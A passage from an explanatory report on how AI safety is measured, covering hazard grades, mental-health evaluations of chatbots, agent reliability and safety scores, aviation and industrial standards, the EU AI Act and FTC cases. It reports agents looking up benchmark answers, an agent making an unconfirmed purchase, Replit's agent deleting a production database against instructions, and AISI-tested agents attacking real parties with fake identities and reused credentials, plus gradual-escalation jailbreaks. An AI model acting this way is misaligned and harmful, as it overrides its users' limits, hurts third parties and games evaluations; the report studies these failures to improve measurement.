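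| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violation rate if the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 3–6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1–3% |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times as many | 0.1–1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

Only the top grade has an absolute standard. If MLCommons switched to a reference with a rate of 0.6%, a model at 1.2% would drop from Good to Fair even if the model itself stayed the same. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons acknowledges this limit, and that a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

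Grading each hazard separately partly solves the problem of pooling unlike harms. Suppose a test has 100 prompts in each of the 12 categories and a model gives 12 unsafe answers. Its overall score is 99% whether it fails once in every category or 12 times on suicide. Separate grades would show that difference, but not how severe the failures within a category are. An answer that encourages someone to attempt suicide is far worse than one that breaks a rule about how to mention a helpline.

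### Single messages and long conversations

In a system card, a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and the model's behaviour as an agent, so no single percentage could summarise it. In a post on protecting users, Anthropic gives a more detailed breakdown for suicide and self-harm in slightly older models.

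| | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answer to one message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of one harmless message | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate behaviour over a long conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate continuation of a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, all three models look nearly perfect, and the two newer ones are practically tied. In long conversations, the two newer models are eight points apart, and Opus 4.1 fails almost half the time. The first row alone would also make Opus 4.5 look like only a tiny improvement on Opus 4.1.

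Anthropic also tested ambiguous messages, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress, but the post gives no rate for them. The long conversations varied in severity, but each model has only one percentage for all of them, so a reader can't tell whether the 14% that Opus 4.5 got wrong were mostly clumsy replies or dangerous ones.

Part of the gap between short and long tests exists because a long conversation has more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1.4% chance of failing, a conversation with ten replies would fail about 13% of the time. The grading also differs, since the long test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

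But long conversations also bring new dangers. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the November 2026 post's observation that people get harmful information out of a model by gradually escalating their requests, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard gives the example of a user who plans a romance scam while pretending to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

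Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The whole conversation fails if the tested model gives one inappropriate reply. This rule is sensible for finding failures, but it makes the count stricter without making it more sensitive to their severity.

### When refusing is the failure

A model that refused every question about suicide could get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. Anthropic considers this a flaw in the measure. Ryan reports that Anthropic wrote in a post, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Refusal is an error of omission because such a user may need a sympathetic reply and help reaching another person.

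Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is a related problem. A nurse who asks about an overdose may need the answer to treat a patient. Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful answers and needless refusals, and the table above includes both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests and gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One of the tests measures whether a model still refuses when people try to get around its safeguards.

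A score that combines the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals stops a model from scoring best by refusing everything, but it again lets one kind of harm offset another. If the two rates counted equally, one fewer refusal per 100 harmless requests would offset one extra dangerous answer per 100 harmful ones. Reporting the rates separately avoids this, but a needless refusal to a novelist would still count the same as one to someone in crisis unless the test separated them.

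### OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide

OpenAI's October 2025 post is the best-known attempt to quantify these conversations. In it, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week and compared an updated GPT-5 with the version released that August. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the total the Australian Psychological Society used. Test failures are responses that did not comply with OpenAI's policies.

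| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Implied number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Compliant on the test, before | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant on the test, after | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on the test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

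The groups overlap, so the head counts can't be added together. The counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI uses a detection system to find these conversations, which are very rare. It estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages in that million, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, twice the number of real cases.

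OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and states that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide by 1.2 million people therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them a week. In the last two rows of the table, the update seems to have helped far more with psychosis than with suicide on the test, but OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real use is the same for both.

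The post reports that failures fell by 65% but doesn't give the failure rate in real use before or after the drop. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant exchange a week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 people a week with a poor response, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200. These figures don't count people harmed, because a poor response here means any that didn't fully comply with the policy.

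OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. They found 39% fewer undesired responses on severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. But the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. That disagreement is too small to explain a rise from 27% to 92%, but a difference of one or two points between models would mean very little.

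### Criticism and later evidence

One of critics' two main reasons for caution was that the company had written the policy, run the test and reported the result itself. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that the New York Times published an opinion article by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the day after the post. Adler argued that the public deserved more than the company's word that it had dealt with the problem.

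The other concerned harm that builds up slowly. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts warn chatbots can encourage emotional dependency and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, particularly in people with a history of mental illness. A test that grades individual conversations could miss this harm, because every reply might be acceptable while the person gradually stops seeing friends.

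In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published independent data from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

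This supports the claim that models have improved a great deal, though it doesn't confirm OpenAI's percentages. A single average for "recent models" would be misleading, since the worst of them reinforced delusions about 18 times as often as the best. Because Transluce graded 14 kinds of behaviour separately, it could identify that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and that a few helped write farewell notes.

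Transluce's rates don't describe ordinary use either, because its 157 simulated users included many difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic also helped by supplying anonymised information about real chats, and they and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to their systems. Transluce published the conversations, the grading and a template of its agreements with the companies, so outsiders can check more of its work than they can of OpenAI's.

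### Why developers still need averages

A fixed test is the most practical way to notice that an update has made a model worse. Real conversations are poorly suited to this because no two are alike, as Transluce points out, whereas simulated users can present every version with the same problem. Real crises are also hard to collect. At a rate of 0.05%, a random sample would need about two million messages to include 1,000 that show signs of suicidal thinking.

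With 1,000 test conversations, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about two points. If the next version scored 88%, the developer would have good reason to suspect a real decline and could hold back the release. This comparison works even if the test conversations are much harder than real ones. Hard conversations are better, because a test that every model passes 99% of the time can't show much change.

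Harmful-response rates for two versions of a model can be compared only if the test stays the same. OpenAI warns that its policies and methods will change, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A developer that tightens its policy should retest the old model under the new rules, because otherwise the stricter policy could make a better new model look worse.

### What a safety figure would need

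In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers seeking grants, Anthropic asks for cases at several levels of severity and results that can be broken down by level. Readers could then see whether an improvement came from fewer dangerous answers or just fewer awkward ones.

Results for smaller groups are less certain, however. The guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. With 100 conversations, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about seven points, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 78%. If only 20 of those conversations were at the most severe level and the model passed them all, its true failure rate at that level could still be as high as 14%. A developer that reports results by severity therefore needs many more cases at the most severe level and a confidence interval for each level.

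Evaluators also need to weight the results by how often each kind of exchange occurs in real use. Suppose one version of a model fails on 1% of single messages and 20% of long conversations, and another fails on 3% and 10%. On a test in which 90% of the cases are single messages, the first version looks safer, with a failure rate of 2.9% against 3.7%. If half of the relevant exchanges in real use are long conversations, the first version fails 10.5% of the time and the second 6.5%.

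This calculation requires usage data that developers have and outsiders mostly lack. Transluce has released a privacy-preserving dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which should help other researchers choose more realistic weights. Those researchers would still be weighting answers by how bad a judge thinks they are. Finding out how the answers affected people would require following up with users, some of whom were in crisis when they wrote.

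## What do pass rates and uptime leave out when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. When an agent fails a task, it may change nothing, or it may delete files, spend money or access systems that are off limits. A pass rate counts each of these outcomes as one failed task, and none of them affects uptime as long as the service keeps running.

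### Failures that do damage, and passes that break rules

Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that manage a company's files, both 80% accurate. The first sometimes misnames a folder or puts a document in the wrong place, which someone can fix in seconds. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. Their real example of unwanted spending is OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. According to a Washington Post headline, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

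An agent can also pass a task while breaking a rule. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, an agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. Suppose an airline's agent changes a booking at a caller's request without checking who is calling. If the caller is the passenger, the database is correct and the agent passes, but skipping the same check could let a thief who guessed a booking number change someone else's flight.

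Agents have also passed by looking up the answers. GAIA, the other benchmark in the study, asks questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosts GAIA's answers. The researchers have since blocked the common copies and removed the answers from a file that the agents could open. Until then, a high pass rate could partly reflect how well an agent found the published answers.

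### Passing once and passing every time

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or triggered faults in about a fifth of the tool calls.

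Two common scores for repeated attempts are pass@*k*, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k*, the share it solves every time. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of solving the task at least once and a *p*ᵏ chance of solving it every time. Here are the results for the two agents from the first section, which have the same average.

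| | Solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 | Solves any task four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one pass in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five passes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Pass@*k* is reasonable when someone can throw away the failed attempts, as with drafts of a computer program, but misleading when every attempt has consequences. An agent that deletes a customer's booking on the first attempt and handles the second one correctly gets full credit under pass@5. Pass^*k* is stricter, but it still treats a harmless failure the same as a destructive one.

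Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

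Reliability lags behind accuracy, but the size of the lag depends partly on the scales, and the raw increases exaggerate it. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent passes only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The highest scores are 80% for accuracy and 0.87 for reliability. Going from the lowest score to the highest closes 76% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability.

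Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, acknowledge that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The post's consistency scores are out of date because they use the original formula, which gave zero to every task on which the five runs gave different results.

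### A safety score of 0.99

To measure safety, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as cancelling a booking without the customer's consent. The worst violation in a task gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. The safety score is then:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity when there is one)

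One agent on the dashboard passes 79% of tasks and breaks a rule in 6% of them, with an average severity of 0.53. Its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.97. Another agent passes only 46.7% of tasks but breaks a rule in 3%, and its safety score is slightly higher, at 0.98. Recent leading models break fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench is a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund.

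Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of overall reliability so that averaging doesn't hide rare catastrophes. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, a drop in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025.

However, the safety score is also an average, and that very agent would get 0.99. So would agents with much milder faults.

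| Severity of violations | Share of runs with a violation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| High (weight 1) | 1% | 0.99 |
| Medium (weight 0.5) | 2% | 0.99 |
| Low (weight 0.25) | 4% | 0.99 |

The weights add to the problem because the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, compared with 24 times in the NOHARM medical benchmark. The cut-offs also look lenient. GPT-4o's instructions place exposure of personal data between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale and label it "high" severity, but the formula treats scores from 5.5 to 8 as medium. Only scores above 8, for things like data loss, get the full weight.

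Reporting safety separately from reliability is therefore not enough. A buyer also needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which the study charts for τ-bench. But so few tasks limit what these counts can show. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so by the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in those runs could still commit one in up to 2.3% of runs. The real uncertainty is greater, because five attempts at the same task are not independent and GPT-4o can misjudge a violation.

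### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's production database, the live one its service depended on. It did so despite instructions not to, and during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive apologised.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed this weakness before release. Grading errors by severity would have shown that the agent sometimes took irreversible actions, and rewording the instructions would have shown whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database. This is plausible if the fault was fairly common. But if an agent deletes a database in one session out of 10,000, a test with 130 runs has a 98.7% chance of missing it.

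Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable than trying to measure such a rare fault. An agent without permission to delete the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. A backup the agent can't reach makes a deletion less harmful. Neither precaution would improve the agent's pass rate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the same research group sent to a US standards body, says undo mechanisms are especially important when no human checks an agent's actions before they take effect.

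### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. In late July 2026 it ran one such evaluation 122 times across seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit misuse to measure what the models could do. AISI (2026) reported that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

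Neither count measures how serious the incident was. Nineteen harmless visits to the wrong website would produce the same total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and invented several online identities to persuade its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. If the reviewer had accepted it, the code could have reached everyone who installed the project. The safety score would not reflect this severity either, because even if all ten runs got the maximum weight, the score would still be 1 − 10/122, or 0.92.

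The 8% rate is also a poor estimate of how often agents in general do this. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol, so an average over seven models describes none of them well. The runs were not independent, since one agent left behind account credentials that agents in later runs found and used. AISI also turned off the safeguards that the public versions of these models have.

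According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real-world harm. Business Standard reports that some of the actions had a limited effect, in contained circumstances. The good outcome is weak evidence that the agents are safe, because in the worst case it depended on an outsider who happened to be paying attention.

### What 99.9% uptime allows

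Engineers also call uptime availability, and they can calculate it from two averages:

Availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A service that runs for 999 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%.

| Availability | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes |

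Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their study because it depends on the servers, not on how the agent behaves. People also use availability percentages such as 99.9% for task success, which is confusing. Princeton University's response uses them this way when it says that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which no current agent comes close to.

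Measuring uptime can even make a safety measure look like a failure. With a 99.999% uptime target, shutting down a misbehaving agent for an hour would use up more than 11 years of allowed downtime. If the agent is deleting records, every extra minute it runs makes the damage worse.

For other systems, downtime is itself the hazard. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond every time conditions call for a shutdown. If it were unavailable 0.1% of the time, at random, it would miss one emergency in 1,000. But outages don't always happen at random, and an earthquake that damages the reactor could also cut power to the protection system. An annual average doesn't show whether outages coincide with emergencies. It also doesn't distinguish 8.8 hours of downtime spread over a year in short interruptions from 8.8 hours in a single night. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital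 that relied on an agent to watch its patients overnight.

An outage can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task. The agent might cancel a passenger's old flight and then lose its connection before booking the new one. Or a payment might go through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and charges the customer twice. Most models in the study coped well with simulated faults such as timeouts. But in those simulations, a failed request never took effect, so the tests did not cover double payments like this one.

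## What do safety standards and regulators ask for besides an average?

Safety standards in fields such as aviation set a separate limit for each severity of failure, so a good record on minor faults can't make up for a poor one on fatal faults. To apply the limits, engineers must work out what could go wrong before they decide what to test. Standards bodies and the EU are now extending this approach to AI. US consumer-protection law has a narrower requirement, that companies have evidence for the figures they advertise.

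### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the US, classifies failures by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers of large passenger aircraft these approximate limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
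| Major | Physical distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Suppose one design has a minor failure every 10,000 hours and a catastrophic one every million hours. Another has a minor failure every 2,000 hours and a catastrophic one every 10 billion hours. The second design fails about five times as often but stays within both limits. The first exceeds the catastrophic limit by a factor of 1,000.

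If expected harm were the same at each of the FAA's probability limits, one catastrophe would be as bad as a million minor failures. The FAA doesn't state such weights, but that ratio would be far larger than the one in the NOHARM medical benchmark, which counts a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. Because the resulting limit applies to each condition separately, an aircraft with 1,000 of them could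 meet every limit and still have ten times the intended total rate.

By the rule of three, manufacturers would need to fly three billion hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate such a rate. They instead calculate how often parts would fail in combination. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a one-in-1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and a second part fails once in a million hours. If a catastrophe requires both failures, multiplying the two figures gives a rate of one in a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes such as a fire or a shared design error. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make the same mistake, so one would be a poor backup for the other.

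The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure rate by itself. With narrow exceptions, it requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. These requirements partly answer Leveson's complaint that engineers trust probability estimates too much.

The FAA acknowledges that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined development process, in which engineers check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects, the stricter the process has to be. Such a process is hard to apply to a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and engineers can't trace each requirement to a particular piece of code.

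### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a system may fail, measured per time it is needed if it acts only when something goes wrong, or per hour if it is in constant use.

| Level | Dangerous failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of constant use |
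|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The ILO Encyclopaedia, describing a draft of the standard, says that engineers analyse the hazards before setting the target level. Suppose a reactor would overheat once every ten years without a shutdown system, and the owner will tolerate one such accident in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. The level also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system, so a good test result isn't enough.

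These levels exclude the occasions when nothing goes wrong, which make up most of an accuracy score. For the two imaginary triage programs, each emergency is an occasion when the hospital needs the program to work. System A is 95% accurate but misses 10% of emergencies, so it falls just short of SIL 1. System B, at 97% accuracy, misses 40% and falls far short.

### Safety cases for automated vehicles

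ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing car-safety standards to AI components. Developers start from what could go wrong with the vehicle and derive requirements for the component. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might be to detect children at dusk while they are still far enough away for the car to stop. The developers then have to show that the training and test data include such situations. A detector with high average accuracy over all pedestrians would not meet that requirement if its few misses were mostly children at dusk.

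UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The standard sets no pass mark and no number of test miles. Philip Koopman, one of its main authors, argues that fewer total injuries are not enough to make a robotaxi acceptable.

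For example, a developer might claim that its robotaxi will not pass a school bus while children may be crossing. The argument could be that the cameras recognise the bus, that the software then keeps the car still, and that remote staff can't override it by mistake. Each step needs its own evidence, such as tests at night or with the bus half hidden by a truck. Reviewers also look for "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. One would have been the error made by a remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a bus had no active signals. A low crash rate could support other parts of the safety case, but it would be weak evidence for this claim.

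A safety case can be poor because the people who write it usually want the system approved. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The review partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute complain that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" for something looser. They cite a Google DeepMind framework in which a safety case helps set a target for a model's robustness. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk is tolerable, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets that limit. They also object to claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when the developer doesn't specify what counts as one or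 what probability would be too high.

### Models with no complete list of hazards

Developers of general-purpose models can reply that they cannot follow the traditional method. British regulators could assume that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, but nobody can list all the ways a chatbot's answers might lead to a death. Nobody knows the failure rates either, and an update can change them.

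Khlaaf and West accept that AI systems pose an intractable number of risks, but they don't think this exempts the systems from established safety principles, which they write "would deem many AI systems unsafe and insecure for military use". They argue that "general" safety can't be assessed, just as aviation authorities don't certify a generic vehicle. Someone has to name a specific use and show that the system meets the limit for that use. If nobody can do that, the lack of a hazard list is a reason to keep the model out of critical roles.

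This argument is strongest when a failure could kill people and existing equipment already meets the limit, as in an aircraft's flight controls, and weaker when the current alternative is poor. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians made fewer mistakes with an AI tool than without one, although nobody had a complete list of its hazards. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This difference is a good reason not to assume that equal accuracy means equal danger, but it doesn't show that the clinics' patients would be better off without the tool.

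Engineers can sometimes avoid this choice by giving the safety-critical job to a simpler device. A language model could suggest the rate for a drug pump if a separate limiter, simple enough to test thoroughly, blocked any dangerous dose. The model would then need a much lower integrity level. This works only where a simple rule can recognise the danger, and no such rule can detect bad advice about chest pain.

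### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 applies that idea to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The provider must identify the system's known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Similarly, under the FDA's draft framework for drug-related models, the evidence required depends on how the model is used.

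Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The provider of System B could truthfully declare 97% accuracy, but under Article 9 it would still have to justify missing 40% of emergencies.

The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to one in a billion. It leaves the meaning of "acceptable" and "appropriate" largely to technical standards and the provider's judgement, and providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

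### Evolv and Workado

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims, including claims about accuracy. It brought one such case against Evolv, the maker of the weapons scanners in Baltimore's high schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised scanners that would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

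According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone took into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) recounts the complaint's allegation that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that the false alarms at higher settings removed much of the promised advantage over metal detectors.

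Evolv had also cited a test by what it called a "fully independent" third party. The complaint alleges that the company helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv withheld a longer version of the results, in which the scanners detected most guns but only 58% of knives. Any overall detection rate from such a test would depend on the share of weapons that were knives.

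Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids claims about weapons detection, false alarms and several other matters unless Evolv has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order also let some schools cancel their contracts but imposed no fine.

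Workado claimed its program could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. The program correctly identified non-academic text written by AI about 53% of the time.

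The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports.

These cases, like the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, were about whether a company could support its figures. Even a well-supported figure can be a poor measure of harm. Suppose Workado's detector really was 98% accurate on both human and AI writing, and a university ran it on 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI. It would correctly flag 49 of the AI essays and wrongly flag 19 of the human ones, so more than a quarter of the accused students would be innocent.

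The FTC's standard also doesn't require a product to work well. Evolv could advertise that its scanners detect 58% of knives if it had sound evidence and clearly described how the scanners were tested. A school would then know that the scanners miss about four knives in ten, and would have to decide whether to rely on them.
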